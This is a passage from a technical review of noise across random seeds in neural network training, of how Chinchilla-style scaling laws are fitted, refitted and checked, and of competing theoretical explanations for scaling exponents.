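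Pairing runs can also help. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both methods on the same data splits with the same seeds and comparing them within each pair. If the paired results have correlation r, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − r. Sharing a data split should help, since a hard test set is hard for both methods. Sharing the initial weights probably helps very little in long runs, because changing a single weight by a thousandth is enough to make two runs diverge.

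More runs stop helping if they all share something arbitrary, such as one test set or one hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues write the variance of an average over k runs as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation that the shared choices create. The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. When the group varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs were at best as informative as two complete repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search. Varying everything except that search made the runs worth between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, at no extra cost. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, against 1,070 for a hundred complete repetitions.

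The same group simulated how often common ways of choosing a winner go wrong. Comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Their own rule is based on how often method A beats method B in a random pair of runs. They count A as better only if there is good evidence that it wins more than half the time and that the true rate could be at least 75%. This rule produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. They recommend 29 runs of each method, far more than most papers report.

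### When the spread is not a bell curve

The formula for N describes averages, and it works best when no run is very different from the rest. Coakley and Gundersen examined the whole distribution in 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. Some experiments involved classifying images, and others involved forecasting time series such as electricity data, traffic and weather.

Of the 122 distributions in their main analysis, 71 failed a standard test for a bell curve. With 100 runs, even a small departure from a bell curve can fail the test, so they also measured the size of the departure. It was substantial in 39 cases, 37 of them in forecasting. They then counted unusually bad runs, using a common cutoff based on the middle half of the results. A bell curve would put about 0.35 runs in every 100 beyond that cutoff, but image classifiers had 1.0 and forecasting models had 2.83. The forecasting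 figures come from only four architectures and six datasets, so they may reflect those models more than forecasting in general.

The study found no reliable relation between an image classifier's average accuracy and the gap between its best and worst runs. Better forecasting models tended to be more consistent across runs, but the relation was only moderate.

Longer training narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 11.0 points after 10 epochs to 1.5 after 100, rose to 1.8 after 125 and ended at 1.2 after 200. For Autoformer, a forecasting model, the gap tripled over ten epochs while the average error also rose. A report of noise therefore needs to include the training length, as a report of accuracy does.

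### When one run costs too much to repeat

It is impractical to train a frontier language model 63 times to settle a difference of a tenth of a point. With one run per method, the sample-size formula implies that a comparison is reliable only if the difference is at least about four standard deviations. The standard deviation must then be estimated without repeating the run.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived an estimate that needs only the error rate and the number of test examples n:

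variance ≈ error rate / 2n

The estimate accounted for 99.6% of the differences in run-to-run spread across the 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. With a 5% error rate, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points for 10,000 test examples and 0.5 points for 1,000, so a one-point gain between two single runs on the smaller test set would mean little. The estimate is a lower limit because it leaves out real differences between networks, and it depends on the calibration described above.

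Another option is to repeat the experiment on smaller models and assume that the large one varies by a similar amount. This is risky because Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent effect of size on spread in image classification. In forecasting, they found that the smaller model had the smaller spread in 111 of 138 comparisons, although the largest and smallest architectures produced most of that pattern. It is safer to measure the spread at several sizes. Run-to-run variation also affects every point on a scaling curve, and therefore affects the exponent fitted to the curve.

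An experimenter can also copy a partly trained network and finish training each copy with a different data order, as Frankle and colleagues did to test for stability. This avoids repeating the early steps but underestimates the variation between full runs. Jordan found that the later in training he altered a weight, the less the altered network disagreed with the unaltered one at the end.

For some language models, other groups have already released repeated pretraining runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 separately pretrained copies of the standard-sized BERT, which differ in their initial weights and data order. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of models that generate text, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Researchers can test a claim about these models on every copy without pretraining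 any themselves.

*PolyPythias* compares the runs' scores on language tasks, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training. All three were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is good evidence that the typical course of training at these sizes doesn't depend on the seed, but the largest model is small by current standards.

Ten seeds are also too few to learn much about rare failures. If one run in ten fails, ten seeds will miss the failure about 35% of the time. Even if all ten runs succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. For 25 runs the limit is 11%, and for 100 runs it is 3%.

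## How to fit a scaling law and check the fit

Engineers fit a scaling law to a few dozen or a few hundred small training runs and use it to forecast the result of a large run. Noise from random seeds affects the fitted constants, but other errors can be larger. Miscounting weights, choosing unsuitable runs and stopping the curve-fitting too early have each distorted a published forecast.

### The formula, term by term

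The most widely used formula for a language model's loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, usually called parameters. D is the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss L is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that come next. Researchers estimate the five constants from their training runs.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and text because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. The scaling exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink. With α = 0.35, doubling the number of weights multiplies A/N^α by 2^−0.35, or about 0.78, however large the model already was. We can fit the law without knowing why the terms are powers.

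Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP): for each token, roughly two per weight to compute the output and four to compute the gradient. With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with less text. To find the compute-optimal split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more weights would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

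N* = G (C/6)^a and D* = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, so the model and the text should grow at the same rate and the best number of tokens per weight is the same for every budget. That number depends on A and B as well as on the exponents, so two fits can give the same growth rate for the model but different best sizes at a given budget.

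### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that the best use of compute was to train a very large model on a modest amount of text and stop well before the loss levelled off. In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model would have 5.4 times the weights but train on only 1.9 times the text.

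In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text and did better on a large range of tests. It could have done worse, so the comparison was a real test of their finding, but a single comparison supports the general advice to train smaller models on more text much better than it supports any exact exponent.

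They estimated the split in three ways:

1. Train models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, and note which size reaches the lowest loss for each amount of compute.
2. Fix several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each, and fit a parabola to the loss against log N. The bottom of each parabola is the best size for that budget, and a straight line through the logarithms of the best sizes and budgets gives a.
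3. Fit the whole formula to all the runs at once.

The first two methods put a at about 0.5, and the third put it between 0.454 and 0.455.

Two groups later worked out why the 2020 and 2022 laws differed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained new models on two text collections, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' law and identified three causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the last layer, used too long a warmup for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to model size. With all three corrected, the new runs agreed closely with Chinchilla's law. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the difference came from how the learning rate falls during training, but Porian and colleagues found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential for Chinchilla's law to hold.

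Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference to how the weights were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and many of their models were small. Embeddings make up about 39% of the weights in the smallest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models and about 1% in the largest. Leaving them out makes the small models look even smaller without changing their loss, so loss appears to fall more slowly with size.

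According to one later summary, Pearce and Song found that including the embeddings in the parameter count raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. If β is also 0.366, this lowers a from 0.73 to 0.50, which is the full difference between the two laws. That value of β comes from a different fit, so the match is partly luck. Kaplan and colleagues' curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude, but their slope still depended on whether the embeddings were counted.

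### A refit from a published chart

The third method's answer still didn't match the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, set out to repeat the third method. They didn't have the original losses, but they had a chart that showed each training run as a point, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss as colour.

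The chart was a vector graphic, so the file stored each point's position and colour as numbers. The group used the axis labels to convert the positions to values and matched the colours to the chart's colour scale. That scale had 256 colours for losses between 2 and 5, which limited the precision to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight and losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

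They then fitted the formula as Hoffmann and colleagues had described, by minimizing the Huber loss between predicted and observed log-losses. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. They started the search from a grid of 4,500 points, because a search from a single point can settle on a poor answer. To measure uncertainty, they used the bootstrap, refitting the formula to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn from the original 240 with repeats allowed. The spread of the refitted constants gives their standard errors.

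| Constant | Refit (standard error) | Original, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.6934 |
| A | 482.01 (124.58) | 406.4 |
| α | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.3392 |
| B | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 410.7 |
| β | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.2849 |
| a | 0.5126 (0.02) | 0.454 |

Most of the original's poor fit came from rounding. The published paper gave β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens, this rounding inflates the data term by (10^11)^0.0049 − 1, or about 13%. An exponent on a number this large needs more than two decimal places.

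Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap. After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, one of Chinchilla's lead authors explained the rest. The original program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. A fitting program stops when its progress falls below a fixed cutoff, and averaging over 400 runs makes progress look 400 times smaller, so the program stopped before it reached the best constants.

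The same fault explains the suspiciously narrow interval for a. Each bootstrap refit also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the refits gave similar estimates. The reported interval was 0.001 wide, while Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval, from 240 runs, was about 0.05 wide. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval one-fiftieth as wide would need 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

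The refit gives a value of 0.51 for a, which agrees with the first two methods. Adding the five excluded runs raises β to 0.452 and makes the estimate of B almost useless (12,530, with a standard error of 61,650), but a stays at 0.51. So the reanalysis corrected one of the three estimates and strengthened the main finding.

The earlier result could still have come from errors in reading the coloured points. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided this problem by using a different chart from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which shows loss by position instead of colour. Their program recovered 115 runs and estimated *a* at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also recreated the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut. Both reanalyses use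 the original runs, so they are reproductions and would not reveal a fault in how those models were trained.

### One budget, three answers

Chinchilla's training budget was about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. For the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so G = (167.6/762.9)^(1/0.7136), or about 0.12. C/6 is 9.67 × 10^22, and raising it to the power 0.5126 gives 6.06 × 10^11. The product is a model of about 72 billion weights. Repeating the calculation with the original constants gives very different recommendations:

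| Constants | Best size | Training text | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | about 72 billion | 1.3 trillion tokens | 18 |
| Original, before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |

Besiroglu and colleagues put the original fit's ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, somewhat above the 59 that the formula gives at this budget. Chinchilla was trained with about 20. The published result of the third method is therefore inconsistent with how Chinchilla was trained, and only the refit removes the conflict.

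A threefold error in the ratio raises the loss only slightly. According to the refit, the 40-billion-weight model would reach a loss of 1.978, against 1.974 for the best split. A well-split model could reach 1.978 with about 11% less compute. At this budget, a model with Gopher's 280 billion weights would waste about 47% of the compute.

The loss changes very little near the best split between weights and training tokens, so a somewhat different ratio barely raises it. This also makes the best ratio hard to measure. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP and more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

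### Three ways to count the weights

The refit still relied on the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated them from the published dimensions of each network. The standard formula gave results that differed from the reported counts for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Changing one factor in the formula's attention term from 4 to 5 reproduced 44 of the reported counts.

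Nobody has established which count is right, but the choice hardly affects the fit. None of the five fitted constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per weight under all three counts. The ratio was slightly steadier with the standard formula, falling by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the reported counts.

The group then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would break the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changes A. The exponent stays about the same, and so does the flat trend in tokens per weight, although its level shifts. Adding a fixed number of weights to every model does more damage, because it matters a great deal for a small model and hardly at all for a large one. Additions and subtractions of up to about 40 million weights moved α from 0.199 to 0.481, and the best ratio then rose or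 fell with the budget. (The smallest model has only 42 million weights, so the largest subtraction nearly erases it.)

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results withstand sizable errors in the parameter counts. That is fair for the errors they found in the published counts. But leaving out the embeddings distorts the counts much as a subtraction would, and it was enough to produce a different law in 2020.

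### Bias in the parabola method

Many laboratories prefer the second method because it only requires fitting parabolas and straight lines. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that it can give a wrong answer even when the data contain no noise.

At a fixed budget, the loss rises on both sides of the best model size, and if α and β differ, it rises faster on one side. A parabola is symmetric, so the fitted parabola's minimum is slightly to one side of the true minimum. For exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the error in the fitted line's level is 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The shift is the same at every budget, so it changes the line's level but not a.

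A second error arises because researchers don't know the best size in advance and have to guess where to centre the range of sizes they train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the level is wrong again. If that factor changes as the budget grows, a is wrong as well. Widening the range reduces the error from a bad guess but increases the error from the lopsided curve, so no single width protects against both.

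To see whether this matters in practice, Czech and colleagues used a chart to read off data from the published runs for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. They extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget of the largest model in the family. The parabola method gave about 60% more training text than a fit of the whole formula. If the whole-formula fit is right, training on that much text would waste 6.5% of the budget. They estimated the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

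The estimate relies on the whole-formula fit being correct, although that fit is also an estimate. The price seems to be based on a chip speed of about 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly double what these chips manage at half their peak in ordinary 16-bit training, so the real cost might be nearer $2.8 million. In simulated Llama 3 data, with narrow ranges whose centres drifted, the waste was only 0.2%, so most of the 6.5% comes from where the real runs lay. Once the group removed budgets with badly centred or nearly flat curves, the two methods almost agreed.

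Czech and colleagues also offer a more stable way to fit the whole formula. For any given exponents α and β, ordinary least squares finds the best E, A and B directly, so a program has to search over two constants instead of five. In one simulated example, when the search covered all five constants, the fitting error was about 10^11 times more sensitive in its steepest direction than in its flattest. Searching over the two exponents alone reduced that ratio to about 11.

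### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Even the best-fitting constants are uncertain, because very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. An increase in α can be offset by an increase in A. For a network of 300 million weights, raising α by 0.05 and multiplying A by 2.7 leaves the size term unchanged. If all the runs use networks near that size, both pairs of constants fit almost equally well, but their predictions diverge as networks get larger.

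Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, saw this happen in over 250 runs with five optimizers. They fitted the formula to each optimizer separately, then left out one run at a time and refitted. For AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, A came out as 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, yet the predicted losses barely changed. Comparing two optimizers by their fitted exponents would therefore mean very little. They instead propose fitting the exponents once, for AdamW, and then estimating only how many times more weights or text AdamW would need to match each other optimizer. This is steadier, but it assumes that all the optimizers share the same exponents, and the separate fits are too unstable to confirm that.

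Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the forecasts can differ. They fitted the formula to four published sets of 81 to 149 runs each, using the usual version of the third method. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well and extended each curve to 300 times the largest compute in the data, at 20 tokens per weight. On the most pessimistic curve, reaching a target loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute as on the most optimistic one.

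Part of that spread comes from poor fitting. The usual method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value, and when a fit is poor, many other curves match the data just as well. Their version also averages the errors and keeps the fitting program's default cutoff, so it may stop too early, as Chinchilla's fit did. But the true spread among fits of that quality may be wider, because their search could have missed more extreme curves.

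Forecasts from a scaling law can remain ambiguous even with perfect fitting. In an artificial example with ten noisy points, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two curves were both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error. The two curves' forecasts differed 75-fold in compute. The researchers chose the data to make this possible, so the example doesn't show how often such ambiguity occurs.

A forecast of loss can be accurate to a few hundredths while the matching forecast of compute is wrong by a large factor, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the refit of Chinchilla's runs, the part of the loss above E falls as C^−0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. If E were higher by 0.03, which is one standard error, and nothing else changed, it would take 3.3 times the compute to reach the loss originally predicted for a well-split model at Chinchilla's budget. In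 a real refit, the other constants would shift to compensate within the range of the data, but they need not compensate beyond it.

If every run has the same number of tokens per weight, N and D always rise together, and no fit can reliably separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests such fits on runs with other ratios. On average, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, while Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which combines the two terms differently and has no irreducible loss, explained 50%. In 183 of 900 fits of the Kaplan formula, two of its four constants never moved from their starting values, so fitting programs evidently stop too early with formulas other than Chinchilla's as well.

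Chinchilla's formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes raising the sum of the size and data terms to an extra power, so that a shortage of weights can affect how much more text helps. On a full grid of published runs, this cut the error within the fitted range from 0.77 to 0.41 in the paper's units, but cut the error on the most distant predictions only from 2.46 to 2.32. With a sparser, L-shaped set of runs, the error on distant predictions was 1.57 for the new formula and 9.82 for Chinchilla's. On the full grid, Chinchilla's formula already explained 99.5% of the variation and the new one 99.8%, so a near-perfect fit to existing runs does little to show which formula will predict better far outside their range.

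### What other groups have repeated

New training runs have confirmed the smooth decline many times. Loss fell predictably with size and data in Kaplan and colleagues' runs, in Hoffmann and colleagues' and in the two text collections that Porian and colleagues used. It did so again with all five of Volkova and colleagues' optimizers, across two designs of language model and two datasets. These groups disagree about constants and sometimes about formulas, but not about the decline itself. (This concerns loss only. Scores on individual tasks can behave quite differently.)

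Independent work also supports near-equal growth of weights and text. Porian and colleagues found it by training new models, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite two more teams that found it, one at Google and one at the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, the result seems to be specific to text. Czech and colleagues list a model of mixed speech and text in which β is 1.56 times α, and a model of mixed media in which it is 1.91 times α. These ratios put a at 0.61 and 0.66, so the best model would grow noticeably faster than its data.

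The ratio of 20 tokens per weight is less certain than the rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, because the ratio depends on the text. The DeepSeek team found that the best ratio was lower for better data, so an engineer who cleans up a dataset and keeps the old ratio may train too small a model. The training recipe also affects the ratio, as it did when Kaplan and colleagues used a long warmup for their small models.

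Exact exponents are even less stable. Volkova and colleagues' separate fits gave α from 0.34 to 0.49 and β from 0.24 to 0.38, which is a good reason not to quote anyone's exponent to three decimal places. Taken at face value, the fits put a between 0.37 and 0.44, which would mean that the amount of training text should grow faster than model size. This is weak evidence against equal growth, because the constants were so unstable and every run had at least 30 tokens per weight.

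Long extrapolations have the least support, but a group can test one before relying on it by fitting only the smaller runs and predicting the largest. Delphi, an open project and one of the four sets of runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, was built for this. It has 81 runs for fitting, none above 3.64 × 10^20 FLOP, and seven larger runs for checking, the largest at 10^23. Its makers reported a law that extrapolated 300 times beyond the fitted runs. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fitted the same 81 runs at least as well as the usual method's curve, and whose compute estimates differed at least 14-fold at that distance. A correct forecast is good evidence for the curve that produced it, but to show that the method is reliable, a group would have to fix its fitting procedure in advance and succeed again on other sets of runs.

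## How to test explanations of scaling exponents

Predicting a power law is weak evidence for an explanation of neural scaling, because many mechanisms produce power laws. Even a program that only counts can follow one. Suppose each token in a sequence depends only on the token before it, and a program tallies which token follows which and estimates probabilities from the tallies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that the program's expected loss is close to E + B/D, where D is the number of tokens it has read and E and B are constants. The exponent is 1 and comes from ordinary sampling error.

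The same group trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph of 8,192 nodes, joined at random by about 53,000 edges. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still fell as a power of both model size and the amount of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. Power laws fitted better than exponential curves, with squared errors about 7 times smaller for size and 24 times smaller for data. So a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data, although power laws in natural text might set the exponent for models trained on it.

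An exponent gives a better test, but only if it is derived from something other than the loss curve. Most theories contain a number that a theorist can adjust to match any single exponent. Such a theory can still fail a test if it implies a relation between two exponents, or if someone can measure the adjustable number directly.

### Four accounts and their exponents

In one account, proposed by Sharma and Kaplan and by Bahri and colleagues, the scaling exponent depends on the dimension of the data. The examples lie near a d-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. In the simplest version, a network with N weights divides this surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network is linear within each patch, its error grows with the square of the width. The loss is the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). Chinchilla's refitted exponent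 of 0.348 would require a d of about 11.5, which would have to be confirmed by measuring the dimension of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the account applies to text, because discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive scaling exponents from interference between features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If interference dominates the loss, the loss should therefore fall roughly as 1/m, even if the feature frequencies follow no power law. The number of weights rises roughly as m² at fixed depth and as m³ if depth grows in proportion to width, so the exponent for model size should be about 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

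In a third account, the task consists of independent patterns ranked by strength. If pattern k contributes k^(−(1+s)) to the loss and the network has learned the n strongest, the rest add up to roughly n^(−s). Theorists can work this out exactly for kernel methods, which keep their features fixed while they learn. But Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that these results offer limited guidance for language models, which learn their features.

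Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar arithmetic to skills. They propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which it learns from the most used to the least. If a chunk's frequency of use falls as a power of its rank, the loss falls as a power of the number of chunks learned.

### Testing the discrete-skills model

Suppose the k-th most used skill has frequency k^(−(1+α)), and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies. The two exponents then follow in a few steps:

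1. A network with N weights has room for a number of skills proportional to N. The skills it lacks leave a loss proportional to N^(−α).
2. To learn a skill, a network must see it some fixed number of times. In D tokens, skill k appears about D × k^(−(1+α)) times, so the network learns the first D^(1/(1+α)) skills or so.
3. The remaining skills leave a loss proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)).

The data exponent should therefore be β = α/(1+α). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives the same pair of exponents. It links both to Michaud and colleagues' model, and also links the data exponent to an earlier toy model by Hutter.

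Chinchilla's original fit had an α of 0.339, which predicts a β of 0.253. The fitted β was 0.285, close enough to be encouraging. The Epoch AI refit raised α only to 0.348 but raised β to 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The new α predicts a β of 0.258, more than five standard errors below the fitted value. The prediction is also uncertain because α is, but the gap is about 3.5 standard errors even if the errors in α and β combine in the worst way.

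The conflict also appears in how network size should grow with compute. Substituting the model's relation into the formula for the compute-optimal exponent gives a = 1/(2+α), which is below one half for any positive α. The refitted α gives a = 0.426, which means the amount of training text should grow faster than the network. The refit and Chinchilla's two other methods all gave about 0.5. The case against the model therefore doesn't rest on one poorly estimated constant.

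The theory did not change between the two comparisons. Part of its apparent agreement with the original estimates came from a fitting program that stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists, including Michaud and colleagues, had taken an interest in those estimates.

Barkeshli and colleagues ran experiments that allow the same check on other networks. They fitted the size exponent at fixed amounts of data and the data exponent at fixed sizes, then averaged each. The last four rows below use their averages, with predictions calculated by applying the formula to α.

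| Runs | α | Predicted β | Measured β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Web text, 2 layers, standard scaling of weights | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.511 |
| Web text, 2 layers, μP | 0.501 | 0.334 | 0.408 |
| Web text, 4 layers, μP | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.362 |
| Artificial text that keeps only word-pair frequencies | 0.977 | 0.494 | 0.547 |

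(μP, or maximal update parameterization, is a recipe for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider, so that its features keep changing by a similar amount.)

The μP runs match the model's predictions to within the spread of their own fits, about 0.09, but the standard runs are far off. The measured β is above the prediction in every row, which suggests that a wrong assumption is consistently making the predictions too low.

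Step 1 might be wrong. The model would match both refitted Chinchilla exponents if the number of skills grew as N^0.6 instead of N. Step 2 could be wrong instead, since rare skills may build on common ones and need fewer examples. To match the refit, the number of examples needed would then have to fall as about k^(−0.4). Either change would make the model fit, but each adds an adjustable number, and two adjustable numbers can match almost any two exponents. Defending the model would therefore require counting skills in networks of different sizes or measuring how many examples a rare skill takes.

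Another defence of the skills model is that Chinchilla's formula is too simple, because it uses one β for every model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately at each size, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a few outliers. Their exponents also shifted with the range of runs they included. This weakens the claim that β is exactly 0.366, but it doesn't help the skills model much, because even 0.3 is above the predicted 0.258.

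Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct evidence by using a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills. They tentatively found that how often the skills were used roughly followed a power law that matched the model's scaling exponent. This is the right kind of test because the frequencies are not derived from the loss curve. However, Barkeshli and colleagues report that the size exponent for the Pythia models was fitted without an irreducible loss, and that including one nearly doubled the exponent, so someone needs to repeat the comparison.

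### Predicting an exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They find that it falls as n^(−c). The second is how much uncertainty about the next token remains given the previous n tokens. The part of that uncertainty that more context can remove falls as n^(−γ).

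With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A network can only use a correlation that is stronger than this noise, so the furthest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss comes mostly from the context it cannot yet use, and substituting the distance into the second property gives

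data exponent = γ/(2c)

The group measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

| Text | γ | c | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

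The measured exponents agreed with these ranges on all 8 points of the WikiText loss curve and on up to the first 10 of 12 points for TinyStories. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. When the group rescaled these loss curves by the predicted amounts, the curves fell close to a single curve. Matching a whole family of curves is harder than matching one slope, and the group adjusted no constant to fit the exponent.

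The measurements are not fully independent of model training. Counting word pairs gives c, but there are far too many possible contexts to estimate γ by counting. The group instead estimated γ from how the loss of trained models falls with context length on the largest dataset. The argument isn't circular, because this is a different slice of the data from the curve they wanted to predict, and several architectures gave similar values. But nobody could have calculated the exponent before training any model.

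The rescaling also treats the irreducible loss as zero. As the Pythia example shows, this can make a fitted exponent much too small, so the predicted and measured exponents could agree even if both are too small. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with c between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet the overall loss still agreed with 0.185.

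In these experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism dominates there. They expect the theory to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would not learn quickly enough within the useful context, and others can test this prediction.

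### What the network and the optimizer contribute

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derive an exponent that hardly depends on the text. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When only a few tokens are likely, the scores have to spread far apart. Let s be the size of that spread. While s is large but still well short of its target, the loss is proportional to 1/s and its gradient to 1/s². Gradient descent then increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s². If τ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, s therefore grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

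Liu and colleagues found that the exponent in small networks stayed near 1/3 when they gave the data a power-law structure, added layers, or switched to handwritten digits. They then fitted power laws to Pythia models saved at different stages of training and again found exponents very close to 1/3 in the later stages. OLMo, another family of open language models, behaved similarly. But in Pythia the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept following the same law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, which their solvable equations don't cover, so the regularity in Pythia is better supported than their derivation of it.

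They compare their exponent of 1/3 with Chinchilla's original 0.28. The refitted value of 0.366 is slightly closer to 1/3, so the correction that counted against the skills model slightly favors this one. Neither comparison is a clean test, because Chinchilla's exponent applies to the amount of text, while τ also depends on the learning-rate schedule.

Barkeshli and colleagues' results suggest that the training recipe also matters. On the same web text, the size exponent averaged 0.35 with standard scaling of the weights and 0.50 with μP. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so μP may not explain the whole difference. The choice of runs also affects their claim about data. Under the μP settings, greater complexity lowered the size exponent only up to a point. The exponent fell from 0.98 for word pairs to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and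 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, but it was also 0.50 for natural text.

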